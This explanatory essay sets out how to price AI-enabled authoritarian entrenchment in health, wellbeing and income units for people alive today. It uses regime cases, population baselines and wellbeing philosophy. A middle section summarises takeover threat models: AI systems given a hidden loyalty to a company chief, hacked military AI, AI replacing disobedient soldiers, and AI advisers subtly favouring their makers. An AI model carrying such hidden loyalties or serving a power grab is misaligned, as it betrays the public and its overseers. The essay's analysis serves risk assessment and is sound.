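# Pricing AI-enabled authoritarian entrenchment in welfare terms for people alive today

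## The harm and the units used to price it

AI-enabled authoritarian entrenchment is the use of advanced AI by a regime or a small group to gain political control that the people under it can no longer remove. Autocracy is already common. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion in electoral democracies. Autocracies have tended to end eventually, but Hadshar worries that AI tools for surveillance, persuasion and control could let rulers stay in power indefinitely. Most people under such a regime would stay alive, and some might live comfortably. But they would lose political freedom, which includes free elections, freedom of speech, association and movement, and protection from arbitrary power. They would also lose much of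 their agency, the real power to shape their own lives and the rules they live under.

A funder can't easily compare preventing AI-enabled authoritarian entrenchment with buying malaria nets, because entrenchment has no equivalent to global health's cost per death averted. People often argue against permanent dictatorship by pointing to the generations who would be born into it, but many funders and most governments won't act on that argument. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preventing catastrophes. For catastrophes that kill, the calculation can start from the value of a life, which Jones (2025) notes US policymakers put at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person exposed. A catastrophe that leaves people alive but powerless needs its own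 price per living person, in a unit that health funders already use.

### Four units

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* gives the formula that health charities use, which adds years of life lost to early death and years lived with disability. To get the second term, analysts multiply the years a condition lasts by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). A mild cold has a weight of about 0.006, and late-stage cancers have weights of about 0.5. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses a weight of 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so fifty years of it amounts to about 12 DALYs.

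The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation publishes the disability weights through the Global Burden of Disease study, which derives them from surveys about hypothetical patients. The Unjournal's *About This Workshop*, written for a March 2026 meeting of wellbeing researchers and funders, describes health professionals rating hypothetical health states. Later rounds of the Global Burden of Disease study also asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier. Both groups were asked about health, and none of the health states describes living without a vote.

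The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts health gained, whereas the DALY counts health lost. A year in full health scores 1 and a year in a state as bad as death scores 0. Its main user in England is NICE, which decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for and now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Patients describe their mobility, pain, anxiety and other aspects of their health in a standard questionnaire, and a "value set" converts the answers into what NICE calls a utility value. The value set is based on surveys in which people say how much length of life they would give up to live in better health. For the calculations that follow, a QALY lost and a DALY are close enough to treat as equal.

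The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. It is based on the answers people give statistical agencies when asked how satisfied they are with their lives. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, contrasts this with surveys that ask what people would pay for something. In wellbeing valuation, analysts studying unemployment, for example, compare the satisfaction of people with and without jobs, holding other things constant, instead of asking respondents what unemployment did to them. In Britain they find a gap of about half a point beyond the effect of the lost wages.

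The WELLBY covers more than the health units do, because anything that changes people's life-satisfaction ratings can in principle count. But it requires assumptions that many researchers dislike, namely that a step from 3 to 4 counts the same as a step from 7 to 8, and that one person's 6 means roughly what another's does. The British government uses the unit, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) applies it to the two outcomes that matter most in GiveWell's models, a child's death and a doubling of consumption.

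HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021), which is still in force, values one WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update the guidance, the Chancellor referred to the 2021 document, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

The low figure is based on health. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,158 and assumes that a person in full health reports a satisfaction of 8, while a state as bad as death corresponds to 1. Dividing the QALY value by the seven points between them gives £10,023. The high figure is based on income. The Treasury divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, an estimate of how strongly satisfaction responds to income (explained below), to get £15,649. It then rounds both figures and takes the midpoint, £13,000. Averaging the results of two methods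 is a weak basis for a single value, so the range deserves more attention than the midpoint. To update the value to a later year, officials multiply it by the growth in prices and by the growth in real GDP per head raised to the power 1.3.

The last unit, the income equivalent, is the change in income that would affect a person's welfare as much as the change being priced. No agency publishes a standard table of income equivalents. Economists and grantmakers estimate them either from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid a risk, or from satisfaction surveys, by finding the income change that would shift people's answers as much as the change being priced. In philanthropy, they are used mainly to compare health programmes with cash transfers.

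### Why income goes in doublings

An extra $500 a year doubles the income of someone living on $500 and adds 1% to the income of someone on $50,000. Treating the two gains as equal because the dollars are equal would be absurd, so grantmakers count proportional changes. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, sets out the method of Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy:

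value = $50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the $50,000 scales the result so that one unit is the benefit of an extra dollar to someone on a typical rich-country income. Doubling a person's income has the same value whatever their starting income. The poor person's $500 is worth about $34,700 and the rich person's about $500, a ratio of seventy to one.

There is decent evidence that welfare rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Hickman cites findings that reported wellbeing follows this pattern, and that workers respond to wage changes about as a logarithmic rule would predict. The exact curvature is less certain. The Treasury's formula uses an estimate of 1.3 for how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises, while a logarithm implies 1. At 1.3, a given percentage rise is worth about twice as much to someone with a tenth of the income.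 Logarithms remain the convenient choice for pricing entrenchment, because they give the same percentage loss of income the same weight in a rich country as in a poor one.

HM Treasury bases its link between income and satisfaction on a 2021 estimate by the economist Daniel Fujiwara. Converted to a 0 to 10 scale, the estimate implies that each unit of log income adds 1.96 points. Doubling income raises log income by 0.69, so it adds about 1.36 points. This is a high estimate. Simple comparisons of richer and poorer people usually show a much weaker link, though they have trouble separating the effect of income from other differences between the groups.

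The logarithms also mean that, for large losses, the most a person would pay to avoid the loss is well below the compensation they would need to accept it. Suppose someone on the average British earnings given above loses one point of life satisfaction for a year. By the Treasury's formulas, a 40% cut in income would have hurt that person equally, so they would pay up to about £12,300 to avoid the loss. This is the income equivalent. To accept the loss and be no worse off, they would need 67% more income, or about £20,400, which is the compensation demanded. The two figures are nearly equal for small changes, but for a loss of two points they are 64% and 177% of income.

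HM Treasury suggests testing the compensation figure once a change exceeds about half a point a year. It generally prefers that figure, on the view that people have a kind of right to the situation they start from. Compensation seems the natural measure for someone who already has the vote and stands to lose it. It also gives a larger answer, so anyone quoting a money price for lost freedom should say whether it is the compensation people would require or the amount they would pay to avoid the loss.

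### What grantmakers pay for a year of health

Coefficient Giving values averting one DALY as highly as doubling someone's income for three years, or about $100,000 in its own units. Hickman acknowledges that this is a middling choice, because most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for another year of life. An earlier statement by Open Philanthropy expresses the same rate as two natural-log units of income, which is 2.9 doublings. The organisation arrived at this rate by doubling its previous weight on health.

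GiveWell (2025) instead assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year. On this scale, preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts 2.3, preventing the death of a forty-year-old 86, and preventing the death of a five-year-old 134. These values are based on staff judgments, a 2019 survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, and a poll of about 70 large donors. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025), which describes a grant to repeat the survey work with better methods, reports that about 38% of the 2019 respondents chose to save a child's life whatever income was offered, up to $10 million. An analyst can interpret that as a very high monetary value on life or as a refusal to trade life against income, and the exchange rate between the two depends heavily on the interpretation. GiveWell calls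 its own approach unsatisfactory.

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) ran survey experiments with 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries. They found that the typical respondent would accept at most about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. This limit doesn't translate directly into doublings of income, because falling into poverty can mean losing far more than half of one's income.

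### The reference person

This section illustrates the conversions with an invented reference person, who has 40 years left to live, earns the average income for their country and reports a life satisfaction of 6. The neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the person, is 2.

If the reference person dies today, the loss in health units is 40 DALYs. For the loss in WELLBYs, Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the usual method: for each year lost, take the satisfaction the person would have had, subtract the neutral point, and add up the years. (The full formula also has a discount rate and a term for the grief of others; the example leaves both out.) So death costs

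40 × (6 − 2) = 160 WELLBYs

and one DALY equals 4 WELLBYs. In income terms the death costs 120 doubled years at Coefficient Giving's rate and 92 at GiveWell's rate for a year of disability, close to the 86 in GiveWell's own table for a death at forty.

Fujiwara's income estimate provides a check on this. If a doubling of income adds 1.36 points of life satisfaction, 4 WELLBYs are worth 2.9 doublings, almost exactly the value Coefficient Giving assigns to a DALY. The match is partly luck. If income had half the estimated effect on satisfaction, a DALY would be worth nearly six doublings, and GiveWell's figure of 2.3 would look very low.

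The Treasury puts full health seven points above death, which implies 7 WELLBYs per QALY. That is higher than the reference person's rate of 4, mainly because the Treasury's healthy person reports an 8 and the reference person reports a 6. In The Unjournal's *Post-Workshop Survey Results* (2026), Hickman says he arrived at the March meeting assuming 10 WELLBYs per DALY and left thinking 4 to 7 was a better starting point. Converting at 7 instead of 4 would make any loss of satisfaction more than 40% smaller in DALYs.

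Most of the difficulty comes from the neutral point. Dupret and Plant collected the available estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Surveys that ask when life becomes worse than death give low values, and those that ask where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction give high ones. The table applies several values to the reference person. Its last column converts a different harm, a full 40 years of life with satisfaction one point lower.

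| Neutral point | Basis | WELLBYs lost by dying | WELLBYs per DALY | One point lost for 40 years, in DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, on when life is worse than dying | 218 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 75 people in the UK, trading length of life against quality | 160 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.82 | Average of the estimates | 127 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 5 | Middle of the scale | 40 | 1 | 40 |
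| 6.05 | 101 people, on the lowest level at which an extra year is acceptable | −2 | Below zero | No meaningful rate |

Living forty years at one point lower is a quarter as bad as dying if the neutral point is 2, and exactly as bad as dying if it is 5, even though the person's life is the same in both cases. Someone who wants entrenchment to look terrible compared with malaria can therefore do so just by raising the neutral point, and a sceptic can lower it.

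Both ends of the range have uncomfortable implications. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of the many people who report less than 5 harms them, while a neutral point of 0 implies that no life, however agonising, could be bad for the person living it. Dupret and Plant think the choice depends partly on what one takes wellbeing to be, and they advise analysts to show results at several values. They also advise against relying on the British study behind the figure of 2, since it is small and its paper isn't publicly available. Better support for a value near 2 comes from an unpublished survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, which found 2.39 and 2.54 with two versions of the question.

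### The sum to fill in

With the units in place, the expected loss from entrenchment is

probability × people affected × years × loss per person-year

where a person-year is one person living under the regime for one year. The structure is close to the one that Hickman describes for ordinary grants, which multiplies yearly benefits by years of benefit and chance of success, then divides by cost. To judge a particular grant, the probability to enter is the amount by which the grant lowers the risk. The people affected are those alive today, and the years can't exceed what they have left to live, which for the reference person means 40 even if the regime lasts for centuries.

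Discounting hardly changes the comparison between years lived under the regime and years lost to a death, if the regime starts now and does steady harm. The Treasury's rate for health and wellbeing starts at 1.5% a year, which would shrink 40 years to about 30, but it would shrink the years lost to a death in the same way. If the regime began in twenty years, discounting would reduce its harm relative to that of a death today.

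The loss per person-year is the hardest term to estimate. A one-point drop in life satisfaction would make it 1 WELLBY, or a quarter of a DALY, but nobody has settled how large the drop is. Lost freedom has no agreed value in any of the four units. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* names autonomy as something donors might value that GiveWell's weights leave out. According to Hickman, when staff at Coefficient Giving had to value getting an accused person to trial sooner, they used a health or income benefit that seemed roughly as valuable to the beneficiary. HM Treasury acknowledges that it can't easily put a money value on the peace and security that defence provides, and it typically compares defence proposals by what they cost to reach a given result. An analyst who wants a figure for a year without political freedom has to build it from the deaths and lost income that come with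 authoritarian regimes and from any evidence on how people feel about living under them.

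## Specify who loses which freedoms, and compared with what

An entrenched regime might murder its people, or it might keep them rich and ignore what they want. A single estimate of the welfare loss can't cover both. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. If the victims had 40 years left to live, as the reference person does, the average loss across the population was 10 years of life, or about 2.5 DALYs per person-year of rule. A one-point drop in life satisfaction is a loss of 0.25 DALYs per person-year, a tenth as much.

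The loss also depends on how free people were to begin with. A dictator who took over Denmark would take away far more freedom than one who replaced the generals in Myanmar. So before estimating any loss, an analyst has to specify the kind of regime, who lives under it, and how those people would have lived otherwise.

### How a small group could take control

Hadshar describes three routes to extreme power concentration and worries most about combinations of them. The quickest is a power grab, in which a group uses AI to seize a government or another powerful institution. Coups usually need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they almost never happen in mature democracies. Military AI could change that. A head of state might order engineers to build systems that obey him personally instead of the law. An AI company's chief executive might give its models a hidden loyalty, which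 each generation builds into the next until governments and armies depend on them. Or an attacker might hack an army's systems. Even a small automated force could be enough, because coups succeed when no one else intervenes. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

Economic forces would work more slowly. If AI does most of the work, governments will collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies, so they will have less reason to keep citizens healthy and content. Oil states offer a rough precedent. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar estimates that oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it depends on oil less. The first explanation is reassuring for today's democracies, but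 the second is worrying because AI could end up providing nearly all of a government's revenue. There are too few oil states to tell which is right.

Most people would want to stop either process, but they might not see it happening. Hadshar calls this epistemic interference. It includes secrecy about what AI companies and governments are doing, AI advisers that subtly favour their makers, and personalised campaigns to win over legislators. Some of it could also happen without anyone planning it, because AI could change the world faster than people can follow. Hadshar describes epistemic interference as the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough alone.

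The route affects the price. People willing to seize power by force are probably more callous than average, so a coup makes violent tyranny more likely. The economic route could leave elections in place and voters well off while a few people make the decisions that matter. (In a related scenario, gradual disempowerment, AI systems themselves can end up with the power. The cases below assume that humans hold it.)

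### Why the regime could be hard to remove

Past totalitarian regimes fell because of foreign enemies, resistance at home, or the trouble that followed a leader's death or departure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a similar list and adds technological and social changes that favour new values. Advanced AI could weaken most of these forces.

Strikes work because employers and governments need workers. Once machines do all the valuable work, people have no labour to withhold. A government that cancels an election today risks wrecking its economy, but under full automation it might lose nothing. This argument depends on automation going very far. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar accepts that manual workers could become more valuable for a while, which would give people more leverage and some time to strengthen their institutions.

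*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and those people can refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. That would require AI that reliably obeys, and a would-be dictator could be reluctant to try if he feared that the systems might turn on him.

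AI might also solve the succession problem, since a system that controls the army and the police could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after his death. A regime that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals like those that defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. Hadshar suggests that even without such dominance, states might use AI to make permanently binding agreements that protect each other's regimes.

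These last two arguments matter most to people who worry about regimes lasting for millennia, but a price for people alive today depends on a much shorter period. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years without advanced AI, passing power from father to son twice. For the reference person, a regime is permanent if it can survive four decades of discontent, so the loss of strikes and of disobedient soldiers matters more than immortality or world domination. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that a regime would last forever, and thinks ten or a hundred years would be bad enough.

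### Four cases to price

The table sets out four regimes that differ enough to need separate estimates.

| Case | Life under the regime | Nearest example | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent tyranny | Mass killing, prison camps or famine; incomes fall | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | Years of life, health and income, as well as political freedom |
| Surveillance autocracy | Close monitoring and punishment of critics; incomes stay at today's level | China | Political freedom, privacy and much of their agency |
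| Rich society without a say | Incomes far above today's, mostly from handouts; any elections decide little | Citizens of the Gulf monarchies | Political freedom, agency and any guarantee that the handouts will continue |
| Existing autocracy made permanent | Much as now | Any present autocracy that automates its police and army | The chance of becoming free, and the leverage they still have |

An estimate for violent tyranny needs a length for the violent period and a separate loss for the survivors, who might spend the rest of their lives in something closer to a surveillance autocracy. Multiplying the annual loss from the violence by 40 would overstate the total. At the Khmer Rouge's 2.5 DALYs per person-year, 40 years would come to 100 DALYs, but the reference person would lose only 40 by dying today. Killing at that rate for four decades would leave about one person in twenty alive.

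China is a useful example for the second case, though its repression is probably milder than what AI would allow. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by the American non-profit Freedom House, gives China 9 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. China's score for media freedom has been zero since 2018, and in 2025 its courts sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to another four years in prison. Yet Freedom House recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent there in the third quarter of 2025. People in China still have some power to object, which more thorough surveillance could remove.

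The rich society is the hardest case to find in the real world. In the version Hadshar describes to 80,000 Hours, nobody has a job and candidates win elections by promising the best handouts. AI systems run by large technology companies help to choose the candidates, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The Gulf states are also rich and have weak representation, but they have large numbers of migrant workers with very limited rights. Anyone who uses these states as evidence should say whether the figures include the migrants.

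In the last case, the loss is easy to overlook because daily life might not change on the day the regime becomes permanent. Ordinary autocrats have to keep their soldiers and workers reasonably content, and they sometimes fall anyway, as the rulers of Bangladesh and Syria did in 2024. People under a regime that no longer needs them would lose both the concessions made to keep them content and the hope that the regime will fall. If the rulers then became more violent, the estimate would also include the additional deaths, as a move from this case towards violent tyranny.

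### Abundance and secure rulers

Hadshar considers several reasons why life under such a regime might be tolerable. AI might produce so much wealth that most people live better than today's richest, provided the rulers allow it. Autocrats restrict speech and torture dissidents partly to stay in power, so rulers who can't lose power would have less reason to repress anyone. The rulers could also mean well, for instance if they took control reluctantly to stop a reckless race to build AI.

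She finds these arguments plausible but not very convincing. Rulers can be cruel out of spite or fanaticism as well as fear, and perfectly secure rulers would have no need to keep a promise once it became inconvenient. The argument about repression is strongest for a regime that is already secure. People alive today might have to live through the years before that, when the regime would have as much reason to repress them as ever.

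Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects some redistribution of wealth within rich countries, but she worries that people living on handouts would have nothing to bargain with if the government changed its mind. She also doubts that much of the money would cross borders, given how little rich countries now send to poor ones, and she takes the possibility of mass starvation seriously. One regime could therefore produce the rich society in one country and something much closer to violent tyranny in another.

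Suppose a regime kept everyone rich and safe. Some philosophers would say that people had still lost something important, because having a say in government matters in itself. Others value political power only as protection against tyranny, so they would see no harm in sole rule by a dictator who could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare. It's hard to see how anyone could give that guarantee, so even people who hold the second view should count some expected welfare loss in the rich society, because its rulers might become abusive.

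If AI makes people rich under a dictatorship, it would probably have made them rich under a democracy too, so the extra income isn't a benefit of entrenchment. Suppose the reference person's income would rise to ten times today's level in a free society but only five times under the regime. Under the regime, this person would be much richer than today but would have half the income they would have had in the free society, a loss of one doubling. At Coefficient Giving's rate of three doublings per DALY, that is a third of a DALY per person-year, slightly more than the loss from a one-point drop in life satisfaction. If both societies were equally rich, there would be no income loss, and the welfare loss would be whatever people lose from having less political freedom and agency.

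Concentrated power might bring some benefits that a free society couldn't match. Hadshar mentions less pressure to cut corners on AI safety, an end to wars between great powers, and fewer people with access to dangerous biotechnology. An analyst who expects such benefits should subtract them from the estimated welfare loss. But the struggle for that power could make war and reckless AI development more likely in the meantime, and Hadshar thinks the overall effect is unclear.

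### How many people are already unfree

The most detailed figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to sort countries into four types. In a closed autocracy, the head of government doesn't face multiparty elections. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they aren't free and fair enough, or people aren't free enough to speak and organise for the elections to be meaningful. An electoral democracy meets both standards. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the government, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

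| Type of regime, end of 2025 | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 2.3 billion | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | 3.8 billion | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | 1.6 billion | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | 0.6 billion | 7% |

Therefore, 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. By Freedom House's ratings, 40% live in Not Free countries, 39% in Partly Free countries and 21% in Free ones. India explains much of the gap between the 74% and the 40%. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House gives it 62 out of 100 and rates it Partly Free. Because India has over 1.4 billion people, how an analyst classifies it can change the number of people with freedom left to lose more than any other choice about the baseline.

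Some other countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the true number could be from 74 to 95. They class Indonesia and Mexico as autocracies but are unsure about both. It would be sensible to run the calculation twice, counting India and the other doubtful countries as democracies in one run and as autocracies in the other.

The baseline also changes quickly. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, mostly because of India. Nord and colleagues find that 41% of the world's population now lives in countries that are becoming less democratic, including the United States, which in 2025 lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. An estimate based on figures from ten years ago would count far too many people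 as free.

### Lost freedom and lost chances

Given these numbers, most of the world's eight billion people don't have freedom now, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a world dictatorship as taking it from all of them. Each person loses the years they would otherwise have spent in freedom. For someone in a stable democracy, this is nearly all the years they have left. For someone in an autocracy, it's the years of freedom they could have expected if the regime had eventually given way.

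Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone has 40 years left to live, and that people now in democracies could expect to be free for 36 of those years and people now in autocracies for 8.

2.2 billion × 36 + 6 billion × 8 ≈ 127 billion years of freedom lost

Counting everyone as newly unfree for 40 years gives about 328 billion person-years, more than two and a half times as much. Leaving out people who already live in autocracies would also be wrong, because together they account for more than a third of the total, even though each loses less than a quarter of what a person in a democracy loses.

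A lot depends on the figure of 8 years, which recent history suggests may be generous. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005, 71% had the same rating twenty years later, and only Bhutan had risen to Free. The example gives people in democracies 36 years instead of 40 because they could lose their freedom too. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 11 failed to keep that status.

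The total loss is much smaller if the regime is confined to one country. Entrenchment in the United States would take political freedom from about 343 million people. Entrenchment in China would affect four times as many, but nearly all of their loss would be the lost chance of gaining freedoms they don't have now. War or economic pressure might also harm foreigners, and an analyst who wants to include that harm should estimate it separately instead of counting foreigners among the regime's subjects.

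The comparison also needs a realistic description of life in a surviving democracy. Political freedom includes protection from arbitrary power, so full political freedom is close to what V-Dem calls liberal democracy, which only 600 million people have. The European Union's members average 90 out of 100 on Freedom House's scale, and the United States scores 81. Rich people and companies already have more influence than ordinary voters. Comparing entrenchment with a country where everyone has an equal say would overstate the loss, because it would include shortcomings that existed before the regime.

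The same goes for automation. If AI would have made the reference person's job worthless under any government, the welfare loss from entrenchment includes their lost power to vote for a share of the machines' profits, but not their lost wages.

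## Check whether the measure can register a loss of agency

Before using a measure to price entrenchment, an analyst can test it on two imaginary people. Until they die, Ada and Ben have the same health and income, and both rate their lives at 6 out of 10. Ada can help vote her government out, and independent courts protect her from it. Ben lives under rulers nobody can remove, although they happen to leave him alone. If a measure gives Ada and Ben the same score, it can only register a loss of agency through side effects such as illness or poverty.

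This test proves very little against the WELLBY, because it assumes that Ada and Ben are equally satisfied with their lives, and a measure of life satisfaction will then find no difference between them. It helps to run a second version in which only health and income are equal, and Ben may be less satisfied than Ada because he resents his rulers.

| Measure | Health, income and satisfaction equal | Only health and income equal |
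|---|---|---|
| DALY or QALY | No difference | No difference |
| WELLBY | No difference | A difference if Ben reports lower satisfaction |
| Income equivalent, from satisfaction surveys | No difference | The WELLBY difference, converted into income |
| Income equivalent, from what people actually pay | A difference if people pay to avoid Ben's position | The same |
| Stated preferences | A difference if people say they would give something up to avoid Ben's position | The same |

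Stated preferences are answers to surveys that ask what people would give up to get or avoid something. They can pass both versions, but the size of the difference depends on who answers. Ada might give up a tenth of her income to stay out of Ben's position, while Ben, who has never voted in a free election, might pay nothing to leave it. Ada's answer might also include concern for her neighbours, which isn't a loss to her own welfare. Actual payments are little help because almost nobody can buy political freedom separately. People who emigrate from an autocracy, for example, often want higher wages too.

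### Why disability weights leave freedom out

DALYs fail both versions because the disability weights come from asking which of two invented people is healthier. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) put this question to about 30,000 people, some at home in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and the rest through a website. They used the answers to estimate how severe people considered each of 220 health states. To place the states on a scale from 0 to 1, they also asked some respondents to compare the health benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes the same method in the 2021 round of the Global Burden of Disease study.

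If one of the descriptions mentioned Ben's rulers, a careful respondent should ignore them, because Ben is exactly as healthy as Ada. Surveying more people, or people who have lived under a dictatorship, wouldn't help unless the question also changed.

Salomon and colleagues chose the narrow question deliberately. They considered measuring lost welfare, but the same illness can reduce someone's welfare more in a country without health insurance. They expected judgments about health to vary less between cultures, and they found strong agreement in every country except Bangladesh, where it was somewhat weaker. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection that people agreed because the question was so narrow, and might not agree about effects on quality of life.

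The choice also produces some strange weights. Secondary infertility (being unable to have another child) has a weight below 0.01, so a year of it counts for less than four days of lost life. Critics have long complained that the weight for blindness is too low, since a blind person can be in good health and still find many things harder to do. Living under a dictator is a more extreme case of the same problem.

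Older weights were broader. Turner and colleagues explain that the first version of the study, in 1993, defined the burden of disease as lost wellbeing, and that experts set the weights by how far a condition limited activities such as work, education and recreation. Ben can do all of these, so he would have scored the same as Ada under those weights too. QALYs are also somewhat broader than today's DALYs. A new Asian questionnaire for calculating QALYs covers pain, mental health, energy, mobility, work or school, dealings with other people, and being a burden to others, but not who governs.

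Analysts can still use DALYs to measure the harm to people a regime kills, injures or makes depressed. But a DALY total of zero for a peaceful, healthy dictatorship isn't evidence that its subjects have lost nothing.

### Is Ben worse off at all?

A measure that gives Ada and Ben the same score is wrong only if Ben is worse off, and whether he is depends on what makes a life go well. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of wellbeing into three families: hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists.

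For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so Ben is no worse off than Ada if his days feel as good as hers. Hedonists can still hate dictatorship for the fear and suffering it usually causes. But they can ask anyone who thinks Ben has lost something more how a loss that never affects how his life feels to him could be bad for *him*.

The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while hiding that none of it was real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things and not just feel as if they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism for this reason. People tend to get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so a hedonist can explain why they dislike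 the machine without conceding that anything except pleasure matters.

Even a hedonist should hesitate before calling Ada and Ben equally well off, though. Life satisfaction is a judgment about life as a whole, and Ben could rate his at 6 while feeling anxious for much more of the day than Ada. To check this, researchers would have to ask both of them how they feel from hour to hour.

On a desire theory, Ben's life goes worse if he wants a say in how he is governed and doesn't get it, whether or not he feels frustrated. Economists came to favour this view because pleasure is hard to measure and compare, whereas they can infer preferences from people's choices and use money as a common scale. The theory also explains why stated preferences do better on the test than satisfaction scores. If Ben wants a vote enough to give up income for one, then on this view he has lost something even if he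 is as cheerful as Ada.

But perhaps Ben doesn't care who governs him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working outside it as a cook or gardener would be like. Someone who grew up under heavy censorship might dismiss elections for the same reason. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

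This helps less than it might seem. Suppose Ben doesn't want elections now but would if he knew more. Giving him elections wouldn't satisfy any desire he has, so a strict desire theorist can't say that he benefits. Anyone who says he does is treating political freedom as good for him regardless of what he wants.

Objective-list theorists believe that some things are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples, and some philosophers add autonomy, in the sense of living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. A good argument for this view is that people want such things because they think them valuable, so it would be odd to say that freedom is valuable only because people want it.

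Critics call these theories elitist. One reply is to count an item only when the person also wants or enjoys it, so an item wouldn't count for Ben if he were indifferent to it. Another is that a theory can be elitist and still be true.

Ben chooses his job, religion and friends as freely as Ada does, so he may have plenty of personal autonomy. Judged against a list, he is worse off only if the list includes some control over the rules he lives under, or protection from other people's power. Putting political freedom on a list also doesn't settle how much weight it should have. A philosopher can be certain that it belongs there and still have no idea whether a year without it is as bad as a year with a mild cold or a year of blindness.

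### When people stop wanting freedom

If people's desires shrink to fit what a regime allows, both satisfaction surveys and stated preferences will understate their loss. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences but disagree about what counts as one. Ingrid Robeyns compares several accounts in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts).

Jon Elster illustrates adaptation with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He sees it as an unconscious way of escaping the pain of wanting something impossible. Amartya Sen is more concerned with the result. He argues that people who are hungry, ill and homeless can still score well on happiness if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies", so happiness is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, and treats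 a lack of interest in them as suspect if injustice, ignorance or habit produced it.

These accounts apply to different people. A Dane who loses the vote and gradually persuades herself that politics was never worth the trouble fits Elster's model. A young North Korean who has never thought of choosing the country's leader fits Nussbaum's model but not Elster's, because he never had a desire to give up. About three-quarters of the world's people already live in autocracies, so the account an analyst accepts affects how many people's answers need correcting.

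The standard objection to any correction is that it's paternalistic. If Ben says he's content, an outsider who marks his score down is claiming to know his interests better than he does. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that theories with stricter tests for which desires count could encourage policies that override what people want. The outsider may also be mistaken. Robeyns reports the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that observers can mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Someone who lived through a civil war might be right to value order well above elections.

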